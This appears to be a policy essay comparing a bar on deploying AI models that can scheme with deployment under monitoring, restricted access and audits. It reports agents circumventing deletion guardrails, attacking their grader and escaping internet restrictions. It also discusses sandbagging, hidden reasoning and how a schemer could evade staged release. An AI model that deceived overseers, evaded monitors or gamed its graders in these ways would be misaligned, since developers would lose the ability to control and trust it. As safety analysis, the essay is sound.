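# Models Capable of Scheming: Withhold Them or Deploy Them Under Safeguards

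## What the threshold measures and the two ways of using it

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release. One of these is the ability to scheme, which means to deceive the developer by hiding an aim that nobody meant the model to have, pass the checks, and work against the people overseeing it. A developer who concludes that a new model could scheme successfully can withhold it or deploy it under monitoring, restricted access and auditing. People who work on AI safety disagree about which is right. Following their disagreement requires a few terms, which writers in the field do not all use in the same way.

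### Scheming and the abilities behind it

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals the developers did not intend. Suppose a company uses a coding agent it built, a model that writes and changes software on its own over many steps. Training has left the agent with an unintended goal, such as keeping its own access to the company's systems as wide as possible, and it is asked to tidy the code that controls permissions. If the agent widens its own permissions and lists the change in its report, an engineer reads the report and reverses the change. The agent is misaligned but not scheming, because it acted openly. It would be scheming if it made the same change but described it as routine maintenance because an honest description would get the change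 reversed.

Milder versions of this already happen. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents, describes coding agents that circumvented guardrails against deleting files and deleted important ones. It reserves "scheming" for covert misalignment and calls similar conduct, such as open misalignment, "scheming-related".

Other definitions are narrower. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI agents, instructs its human annotators to count conduct as scheming only if the agent has a long-term goal of protecting itself or gaining power. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) narrows the term further, to models that perform well in training as part of a plan to get power later. The broad definition seems better for deployment decisions. An agent that covertly corrupts a company's code does the damage whether it wants power or is unusually attached to finishing tickets, and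 the precautions are mostly the same.

Carlsmith describes something close to deceptive alignment, a form of scheming in which a model behaves well in training and testing so that its developers will deploy it, and pursues other aims afterwards. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives a toy example. Training rewards a robot on a three-by-three grid for reaching corner A, but the robot's own aim is to reach corner B. It plays five rounds, and only the first two are training. If it goes to B in either of those two, training changes its aim to A. After them, its aim no longer changes. A robot that goes to B in the first round gets there only once, because it goes to A in every later round. If it instead goes to A in both training rounds, it can go to B in the remaining three. So a robot that understands the set-up and cares about all five rounds behaves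 perfectly in training.

To scheme during training, a model must have an aim that extends past its next modification, have some understanding of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. Deployment is a natural point for that threat to end, which is why the decision to deploy matters so much.

The second condition is a part of situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself, its training and its deployment. *Taken out of context* (2023) sets a demanding definition, under which the model knows in technical detail how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and has self-locating knowledge, meaning it knows that these facts apply to itself. A man who knows a lot about Brad Pitt, but not that he is Brad Pitt, lacks self-locating knowledge. None of this implies consciousness. *The Alignment Problem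 from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats situational awareness as a skill that models can have to different degrees and that testers can measure in behaviour.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. The coding agent needs both situational awareness and stealth. It has to work out that it is changing live code rather than taking a test, and that a person reads its summaries but not every line. Then it has to act on that knowledge without being noticed. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a single threshold for the two abilities, which a model reaches when it has enough of both that, without further measures, Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control".

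Situational awareness also makes the threshold harder to measure. A model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and may then underperform on purpose (sandbagging).

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and where it runs

The threshold measures scheming capability, which is what a model could achieve by scheming if it tried. This is separate from propensity, which is how likely the model is to try. To keep the two apart, Balesni and colleagues define the capability conditionally. They ask whether a model, given a goal and a strong incentive to scheme for it, can realise that someone with opposing goals oversees it, and can then play along for the time being, evade the oversight, or try to change the overseers' minds. A developer can't learn from this whether the model has such a goal.

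They also distinguish three grades of the ability, by how easily an observer could spot the reasoning. At the lowest grade, the model plans its deception openly, for instance in its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. At the middle grade, it still writes the reasoning down but can make it look innocent. At the highest, it needs no visible reasoning at all. A threshold at the lowest grade catches models that a careful reader could supervise, while one at the highest lets through every model that can disguise its written reasoning but still needs to write it. Two people who both favour "a threshold for scheming capability" may therefore want it to catch quite different models.

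Capability and propensity can also move in opposite directions. Models will probably become more able to scheme as their general capabilities improve, while *Scheming in the wild* raises the possibility that better alignment techniques will make them less inclined to. A capability threshold would then block successive models even though each was less dangerous in practice than the last. Propensity could also rise, and a developer who looks only at capability would not know.

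Where the model runs also matters. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that develops it. This differs from development because the system is doing real work. External deployment makes the system available to customers or the public. Internal deployment can still be risky. The coding agent, for example, is deployed internally and can change the company's own software. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than anything a customer sees, and that outsiders have no independent way to tell what is happening. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, the most advanced systems will be used inside the companies that build them before they are used anywhere else.

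### The two rules

Both rules apply when a model is found to be above the threshold for scheming capability. Under a deployment bar, the developer does not deploy the model, even with monitoring or auditing, unless the finding changes or the developer changes the rule. Under a safeguard trigger, the developer may deploy the model, but only with stated control safeguards, such as monitoring, restricted access and auditing, that are meant to prevent harm even if the model is scheming. The two rules do not differ for models below the threshold.

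Neither rule is complete. A bar on deployment must specify whether it covers internal use as well as external release. If it covers only external release, the developer can keep using the coding agent internally with the same permissions. If it covers internal use too, the developer can do little with the model except study it. Published policies differ on this point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers external deployment, but it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

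A trigger has to specify how good the safeguards must be and who decides that they are good enough. A lax standard makes the trigger a formality, while one that no existing safeguard can meet bars deployment until someone builds a better safeguard. Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness is a trigger, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the same form for the capability level it calls High. The framework rules out deployment at that level until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and leaves whoever applies it to decide what counts as sufficient.

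### What a developer can argue

To show that a model is safe enough to use, a developer can write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The form is an old one. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For scheming, Balesni and colleagues organise the argument around a product of three probabilities:

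P(unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes an unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

A safety case has to make the product small, which it can do by making one factor very small. The paper describes four kinds of argument for doing so.

A scheming inability argument addresses the first factor by claiming that the model lacks the awareness or the reasoning to scheme at all, even if it tried its best. The evidence comes from tests of scheming capability. These tests have to be well designed and bring out the most the model can do, which includes showing that it is not sandbagging.

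Harm inability addresses the third factor. It means the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it. Whether this is true depends on the model's job. For example, a model with dangerous powers of persuasion cannot use them if it only sorts items into categories.

Harm control is also an argument against the third factor. The claim is that the model could do the harm if left alone, but control safeguards would stop it. The evidence comes from control evaluations, in which a team of people takes the model's place and tries to defeat the safeguards. A good result means little unless that team is better at the task than the model, and Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to demonstrate that.

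The alignment argument, which addresses the middle factor, is that the model could scheme but will not, because tests would have caught any inclination to do so or because its training was unlikely to produce one. Balesni and colleagues accept this argument only in a supporting role. In 2024 they saw little agreement on how to make a strong case for alignment, or on whether it was possible to make one.

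By definition, the developer of a model that crosses the threshold can no longer use the first argument, that the model is unable to scheme. P(the model can scheme) is now close to one, so the developer has to rely mainly on one of the other three arguments. Balesni and colleagues work through a hypothetical case. An agent inside an AI company can do tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours, and it prepares the data on which the company trains specialised models for its partners. The worry is that it will corrupt the data so that those models misdirect payments. The agent does well on tests of visible scheming and shows basic ability at obfuscated scheming, and nobody reads all its reasoning, so the scheming inability argument fails. The developer then simulates the job and instructs the agent to carry out the sabotage. The agent succeeds about half the time, so the harm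 inability argument fails too. The developer therefore has to rely on harm control, with alignment as a supporting argument.

The numbers are made up, but the arguments would plausibly fail in that order. The abilities that make an agent useful for a day of unsupervised engineering are much the same as those that would let it do damage. In practice, then, using the threshold as a safeguard trigger for a capable agent means relying on control safeguards and, to whatever extent it reassures, on evidence about the agent's propensity to scheme. People who favour a deployment bar doubt that this is enough.

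Feakins and colleagues object to how AI researchers have used safety cases in general. In aviation or nuclear power, they argue, the safety case is developed alongside the system, from the first design decision to decommissioning. An aircraft is safe to fly because of choices its engineers made throughout, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. Safety cases for AI mostly arrive after development, as a justification for deployment. Balesni and colleagues partly avoid this objection, since they want their arguments applied during training and internal use too. But it still counts against both rules, because each applies only once the model exists, after the choices that shaped its propensities have been made.

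### The basic comparison

The choice between withholding and deploying can be put as a sum. Let p be the chance that the model schemes in a way that would do serious harm if nothing stopped it, c the chance that the safeguards prevent the harm, H the size of the harm, and B the benefit lost by withholding the model. The developer should withhold if

p × (1 − c) × H > B

The left side is the expected loss from deployment. In an invented example, p is 5%, H is $1,000 billion and B is $7 billion. If the safeguards work 90% of the time, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.10 × $1,000 billion, or $5 billion. That is less than the benefit, so the developer should deploy. If they work 80% of the time, the expected loss is $10 billion and the developer should withhold. The expected loss equals the benefit at c = 86%, so the decision depends on whether anyone can tell an 80% safeguard from a 90% one.

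It depends just as much on p. The table uses the same H and B and shows how good the safeguards must be for deployment to break even.

| Chance of harmful scheming (p) | Expected loss with no safeguards | Safeguards must work at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5 billion | no safeguards needed |
| 1% | $10 billion | 30% of the time |
| 5% | $50 billion | 86% of the time |
| 25% | $250 billion | 97.2% of the time |

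The main positions in the debate correspond to different beliefs about c and p. People who favor a deployment bar think that, above the threshold, c cannot be high enough, or that nobody can know that it is. People who favor a safeguard trigger assume that c can be high and that this can be demonstrated. People who think the decision should depend on a model's conduct believe developers can learn enough about p to act on it.

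Of the numbers in this calculation, p is the least well known. Balesni and colleagues warn that current methods of estimating these probabilities would very likely give miscalibrated results. Carlsmith's estimate of about 25% is subjective and cannot simply be used as p. It applies to goal-directed, situationally aware models somewhat above human level that developers train by standard methods, and it covers any scheming for power, whether or not harm follows.

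Behavioral tests can miss a model that schemes rarely. Balesni and colleagues imagine testing an agent in 1,000 situations that tempt it to scheme, and they also raise the possibility of a schemer that acts on only one opportunity in 10,000. Such a model would have about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and would then scheme around 100 times in a million real opportunities.

Expected loss is a poor guide when harm is irreversible. An expected loss of $5 billion is an average over outcomes, and averages suit someone who can absorb the bad outcome. In the 90% case, each deployment carries a 0.5% chance of the full $1,000 billion loss. Twenty such deployments, if their risks are independent, carry a nearly 10% chance of at least one such loss, and if nobody can undo the harm, the gains from the other nineteen do not make up for it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* adopts the researcher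 Paul Christiano's view that early failures of this kind, even catastrophic ones, would probably be recoverable. As society hands more of its functions to AI systems, many of them could fail together, and at some point recovery becomes impossible. H would then grow as deployment expands.

Setting H to infinity does not fix the calculation, because any probability of harm above zero would then rule out deployment, even for models well below the threshold. The alternative is to cap the probability of harm and leave B out. The judge in the imaginary case does this, accepting a chance of about 0.75% that an attempted act of sabotage succeeds. Nobody in the example asks what the agent's work is worth or explains why 0.75% is acceptable and 2% would not be.

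The sum also assumes that withholding a model reduces the expected loss to zero. If the developer withholds it from customers but still uses it on the company's own code, some of that loss remains, and the comparison should include only the harm that withholding would prevent.

The harm and the benefit in the inequality also fall on different people. The developer loses revenue by withholding, while most of a $1,000 billion harm would fall on others. At c = 80%, the expected harm from deployment is $10 billion and the benefit is $7 billion, so the total favours withholding. But suppose the developer would bear a tenth of the harm and receive $2 billion of the benefit, with the rest going to its customers. Its own expected loss is then $1 billion, so deployment still looks profitable to the developer.

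## The case for withholding models above the threshold

Under a ban on deploying models above the threshold, nobody at the company can argue that a particular model earns enough to justify the risk. Some senior people in the industry accept the reasoning behind such a rule. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety." He believes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety bars on further development.

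But Pachocki is writing about building more capable models, while a deployment bar restricts the use of models that already exist. Other well-known proposals also depart from the plain rule, and they differ on what should trigger the bar and what should lift it.

### Three versions of the bar

Under an absolute bar, a developer never deploys a model above the threshold, however good the evidence about its aims. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, has called for a stricter international agreement to stop work towards superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost everything), with a cap on the computing power used in training. Such a cap would keep developers from building many dangerous models, but it is a crude way to prevent scheming in particular, because computing power is only loosely related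 to a model's ability to scheme.

A liftable bar keeps the model out of use until the developer has positive evidence that the model is aligned, and a clean test record isn't enough. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, defended a similar idea in 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause on the largest training runs. He preferred conditional pauses, in which a developer would commit in advance to stop when tests showed a dangerous ability and would say what it had to demonstrate before continuing.

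The remaining version, a halt on detection, leaves capable models in use until someone catches one scheming. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has proposed such a halt as the least a reasonable company would do. If there were evidence that a model in ordinary use had done something as serious as trying to escape or sabotaging research, the company would tell the public and stop nearly all use, including internal use, of every model of similar or greater capability. It could resume only if an independent group with expertise in AI safety and no conflict of interest concluded that deployment was the company's best way to reduce risk. If a government had appointed a suitable group, that group would decide. The company would publish the decision, the reasons and the group's members before redeploying anything.

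This halt restricts models for their capability as well as their conduct, because it covers models that nobody has caught misbehaving. The company must withdraw a well-behaved model if it is as capable as the one that misbehaved. That makes sense if the two models had similar training and the one that got caught was merely worse at hiding its misbehavior. The company also can't avoid the halt by announcing that it has found the cause and fixed it in a replacement. The independent group considers only whether deployment reduces risk, not how much revenue the company loses.

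### How far Pachocki and Amodei go

Pachocki also proposed a limit that could later be lifted, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. He wants developers to agree on common limits and stay below them "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

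Pachocki would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it did not train on. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity on its internal code, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, that model gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 37%. Pachocki says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, or roughly 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

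Pachocki's best reason for a general measure is that tests for particular dangers can't catch an ability that nobody thought to test for. But perplexity misses the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do and leaves its perplexity unchanged, as Pachocki admits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although almost three years separate them. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have let GPT-5.2 through, along with most of what reasoning models had gained in planning and deception. Pachocki does say "perplexity and other measurements", but a threshold meant to catch scheming would have to rely mostly on the other measurements.

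In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, which is a much weaker measure than a bar on deployment. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the grader that scored their work. It is debatable whether this would trigger Shlegeris's halt, since the agents did serious damage to trust but did it during a test, not in ordinary use. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

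He proposes three steps: companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. But he writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, outsiders would confirm that they had, and the companies would then deploy them. This amounts to deployment under safeguards, with a limit on the rate of progress.

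Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they couldn't. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes AI can be built safely nor how he would find out that he was wrong. The objection is fair, because a promise to stop after a change of mind is worth something only if some observation would cause that change. A rule that models above a stated threshold must be withheld at least specifies the observation.

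Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, came closer to supporting a bar on deployment when he endorsed Amodei's September essay. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Developers could still use the withheld models themselves.

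### From the threshold to the bar

The argument for a threshold starts from the observation that a model's inability to scheme is the simplest safety claim to check. If a coding agent cannot work out who oversees it or keep up a deception, its developer is safe from scheming even if completely wrong about the agent's aims. Testing for these abilities is difficult to do well, but it doesn't require knowing the model's aims.

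Above the threshold, the developer needs to know whether a model has a hidden aim, but good behaviour no longer helps much in finding out. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten comes out of training with a hidden aim, and that aligned models pass a set of behavioural tests 95% of the time. Below the threshold, a model with a hidden aim usually gives itself away and passes only 5% of the time, so about 0.6% of the models that pass have a hidden aim. Above the threshold, a model with a hidden aim can recognise the tests and behave as an aligned model would. If it also passes 95% of the time, 10% of the models that pass have a hidden aim, the same share as before testing.

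Real models will fall somewhere in between. If a scheming model passed half the time, the share would be 5.5%. In the November OpenAI essay, Pachocki predicts that the main forms of alignment auditing will get worse and that models will get better at recognising tests and training.

A defender of deployment can reply that the model's written reasoning may still reveal its deception. This reply is good if the threshold is set at the lowest grade of scheming capability, where models plan their deceptions openly, but it gets weaker as the threshold rises. Monitoring written reasoning has been OpenAI's main method for checking how its models' training carries over to new situations, yet Pachocki reports that the company can rely on it less and less. The models' reasoning now mixes with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, which puts pressure on what the models write. Models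 are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki hopes that research can reverse some of this, and he describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he expects confidence in monitoring to become the main limit on progress.

A developer that discounts a model's good behaviour as evidence of safety has to rely on control safeguards, and tests of those safeguards show little if the testers are less capable than the model. Pachocki notes that as models overtake people on more kinds of task, it gets harder to tell exactly how capable they are. The developer may therefore not know how large the gap between the testers and the model is.

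A developer that withholds a safe model loses some revenue but can release it next month, whereas one that deploys a scheming model may not be able to undo what the model does. This difference favours waiting even when the two mistakes are equally likely, provided that waiting will bring better evidence.

Because of that proviso, the argument supports a bar that can be lifted better than it supports an absolute one. Its objections to relying on good behaviour and safeguard tests concern the evidence that developers can collect now. If someone found a reliable way to detect a hidden aim in a model's internal workings, most of the argument would no longer apply to models that passed that check. An absolute bar requires the further claim that no such evidence could ever be good enough, which the four steps don't show.

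### Is a bar just a ban?

Critics can fairly ask why anyone would accept a permanent ban on a technology with large benefits. Supporters of a liftable bar answer that it would end once a condition is met. That answers the objection in principle, but the condition has to be one that a developer could meet and a sceptic would respect, and so far nobody has written it down. Pachocki set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also left open what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

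His example, "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors", is too weak a condition because even a bad tool would satisfy it. A better condition would require a specific result, so that everyone would know if a developer failed. For instance, one team could train hidden aims into a set of test models, and a second team, not knowing which models those were, would have to find at least 95% of them with few false alarms. Even this test could mislead, since aims that researchers plant on purpose may be easier to find than aims that arise by accident.

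A more troublesome form of the objection is that a ban might stop the research that would allow it to be lifted. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 for this reason. Models then could hardly deceive anyone, and studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says a great deal can be learned from today's models. Pachocki likewise observes that progress on alignment has tended to come from general progress, and that chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, had to wait for models that reason in writing.

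This counts heavily against a ceiling on development such as MIRI's, but much less against a bar on deployment, since a developer can still study a barred model in the laboratory. Supporters of a bar can cite Amodei's own estimate that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. A bar that can be lifted later is one way to get that time, though it would delay deployment.

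### What if only one company holds back?

If only one company withholds its model, it may achieve little. Its customers can buy a rival's model, and if that model is as likely to scheme and no better guarded, the expected harm is about the same as if the company had deployed its own. The company also loses revenue and some of its influence over how others behave. Anthropic once pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026.

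Supporters of limits mostly concede the point and ask for a common rule. Pachocki's limits work only if they bind every developer, although he also says that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Amodei has more faith in example, arguing that good practice by a leading company spreads because recruits tell the firms they turned down why they chose the more responsible one. That may work for easy practices such as publishing risk reports, but it seems unlikely to persuade a competitor to shelve its best product.

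China makes withholding models harder to defend. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the measures he backs to prevent that, including restrictions on advanced chips and better protection against model theft. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows. He also raises a distinction the debate often blurs by asking whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If so, Amodei objects only to pausing alone; if not, China isn't the real reason for his objection.

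The political prospects for a shared limit are discouraging for now. The newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's September essay, but that President Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins" and Xi Jinping dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this is far from a shared limit. The supporters' reply therefore works in principle but depends on an agreement that does not exist. Until it does, a single company's bar is easiest to defend when its model is well ahead of the others, because customers then cannot switch to an equally dangerous one.

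### The reward for not looking

The most damaging objection to withholding is that it gives developers an incentive not to find out whether a model can scheme, because finding that it can would mean losing the product.

The developer in the earlier example stood to gain $2 billion from deployment, and its own expected loss was $1 billion with safeguards that work 80% of the time. If it deploys the model without testing it for the ability to scheme, it comes out $1 billion ahead in expectation. If it tests thoroughly, finds the ability and obeys the bar on deployment, it gets nothing, so testing leaves it $1 billion worse off.

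Suppose instead that the same developer is under a safeguard trigger, and a finding obliges it to spend $300 million on better safeguards, which work 90% of the time. Its expected loss falls to $500 million and it comes out $1.2 billion ahead, so it does better by testing. Testing stops being the better choice if the extra safeguards cost more than $500 million. A trigger with expensive requirements therefore also discourages testing, but a bar discourages it much more, especially for the most valuable models.

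Supporters can reply that the burden of proof should lie with the developer, so that a model counts as above the threshold until its developer shows otherwise. This would remove the incentive to run no tests, but developers would still have an incentive to run weak ones, because they would want the model to fail tests of its ability to scheme. The model may also have an incentive to fail them.

Outside evaluators would help with that. Anthropic has begun working with them inside the company, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. Mowshowitz praises the commitment but reports that the evaluators get less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He thinks Anthropic has already shown that it will write one document to satisfy California's SB 53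 and another that it actually follows.

An advantage of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is that a developer can hardly train a large model without tracking it, whereas it can skip a test for scheming. Comparing perplexity between companies is harder, since each has its own test data and its own way of dividing text into tokens. Mowshowitz notes that Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model directly with OpenAI, reporting 0.819, only because it used the same tokens and OpenAI gave it the test data. A shared test set held by an outside body would solve much of this problem, though the score would still provide little evidence about scheming.

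So the replies weaken the objection but don't defeat it. They are most convincing for a bar on deployment that can be lifted, with outside testing and the burden of proof on the developer. A policy of halting deployment once scheming is detected is hardest to defend, because the evidence comes from monitoring models in use, and a company that monitors less will catch less. Shlegeris's proposal requires the company to disclose what it finds and let others decide on redeployment, but it still depends on the scheming being found. He also guesses that companies that deploy models they know to be scheming will do so less responsibly than he asks.

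## The case for deploying them under safeguards

People who would deploy models above the threshold first distinguish the ability to scheme from the inclination to do so. If one model in ten comes out of training with a hidden aim, as supposed earlier, a developer that withholds every model above the threshold shelves nine harmless models for every dangerous one. The shelved models are likely to be its most useful, because scheming relies on skills that are also valuable in ordinary work, such as planning ahead and working out what other people know.

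Employers face the same problem with people. Any competent bank cashier could steal, so banks limit the cash in the drawer, count it every evening and send in auditors, rather than hiring only people incapable of theft. This comparison makes AI safeguards look a little better than they are, because cashiers are different people, and most of them are honest even if one isn't. A developer runs thousands of copies of one model, and if one copy has a hidden aim, the others probably have it too.

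### Assuming the worst

A developer that doesn't know a model's aims can assume they are hostile and ask whether the safeguards would hold anyway. To answer, it needs to know how capable the model is, but not what its aims are.

A model's abilities are probably easier to measure than its aims. A model that completes a task has shown that it can, and a developer who is unsure of a model's ability can err on the high side. A model may underperform on purpose, but Balesni and colleagues describe training it on examples of good performance at very similar tasks as a partial remedy. The model should then have trouble failing deliberately, while nobody has an equally direct remedy for hidden aims.

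A developer that assumes the worst needs more reliable safeguards. In the invented example with $1,000 billion of possible harm and a benefit of $7 billion, safeguards had to work 86% of the time when the chance of harmful scheming was 5%. If the developer puts that chance at 100%, they have to work 99.3% of the time. The developer can lower this requirement by giving the model a less dangerous job. If limits on what the model can touch cap the harm at $50 billion, a twentieth of the original amount, the requirement falls to 86%, just as it would if the chance of harmful scheming were 5% and the harm were not capped.

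Researchers at Anthropic have sketched safety cases against sabotage in which a developer could argue from either control or alignment. But they admit that it is "not yet obvious what strategies would be viable", because a model that can sabotage monitoring might also sabotage tests of that ability. Measuring a model's ability may be very hard, even if it is easier than proving that the model has good aims.

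### The kinds of safeguard

If the coding agent from the earlier example covertly widens its own permissions, monitoring with human review should catch the change before it takes effect, or soon enough for someone to undo it. Software checks what the agent writes and does, and passes anything suspicious to a person. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, people may judge ambiguous cases better than software does, but they are slow and their work is hard to scale. Logs also let an engineer who catches one bad change search for earlier ones.

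Limits on permissions matter when monitoring misses something. If a person has to approve every change to the permission code and the agent has no access to the payment systems, an unnoticed act can do only limited damage. Limits on who may use a model mainly keep it from criminals. They do less against scheming, because an agent with a hidden aim can do harm while working for an honest customer. Having fewer customers does, however, reduce the number of systems the agent can reach.

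In a staged release, a developer limits the harm from an early failure by giving the model to a few vetted users first and widening access as the safeguards are shown to work. OpenAI began a staged release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the request of the Trump administration, which had security concerns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.

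Outside audits guard against a developer overlooking problems it would rather not find. In November 2026 OpenAI said it would give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its internal models and systems. Apollo, whose task bears most directly on scheming, will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect them doing so, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

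The power to stop a model limits how long a failure lasts. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, which can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room goes down, the models it covers produce no output. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, so a scheme that nobody notices can run for months. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI also halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got past restrictions on its internet access in September 2026.

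The mix of safeguards changes as a model moves towards release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes confining models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment at scale after external release. Confinement has to loosen along the way because a model can't do useful work while cut off from everything it needs to work on.

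Developers combine safeguards because each one misses some attempts. If two safeguards each miss one attempt in ten and their failures are unrelated, together they miss only one in a hundred. But a scheming model could wait for an occasion when it expects both to fail, so the failures may well be related, and the combined miss rate could be much nearer one in ten.

### What tests miss

Supporters also argue that a developer can learn things by watching a model in use that it can't learn from tests. Balesni and colleagues accept that some capabilities may appear only in wide deployment, when a model interacts with millions of people and other AI systems. They expect the gap between tests and real use to grow as models take on more complex tasks.

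The schemer described earlier, which acts on one opportunity in 10,000, would probably pass 1,000 tests. Suppose a few vetted customers give it 100,000 tasks, each of them an opportunity, and monitoring catches half of its attempts. It would make about ten attempts, and the developer would have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one. On average, one attempt would get through before the first catch. That risk is well worth accepting if the early tasks are too minor for one bad act to matter, but the missed attempt could be disastrous if the tasks are more consequential.

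The calculation works for a schemer that misbehaves at random times. One that was waiting for wider access would behave well during the low-stakes stage, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it was safe. Staged release therefore gives good evidence about careless models but much weaker evidence about deceptively aligned ones, which are the models that most worry supporters of withholding.

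### What the models could do

Some of the claimed benefits of deployment are in cyber defence. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* (2026) reports results from Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted defenders access to advanced models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used the models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions rely on, all of which now have fixes. In a review of 27 software projects using several frontier models, including OpenAI's, the projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. OpenAI is promoting its own product, but the maintainers made these assessments. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief advantage before attackers get similar tools, and a developer that withholds its models would waste that advantage.

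Safety research matters more to this debate because it could lower the risk from later models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) argues that models already help build their successors, so alignment research may fall behind unless models help with that too. Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a test of this idea at Anthropic. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again.

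The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The researchers took the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. They set the result to zero if the score on any benchmark didn't improve, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on one test and neglecting the rest.

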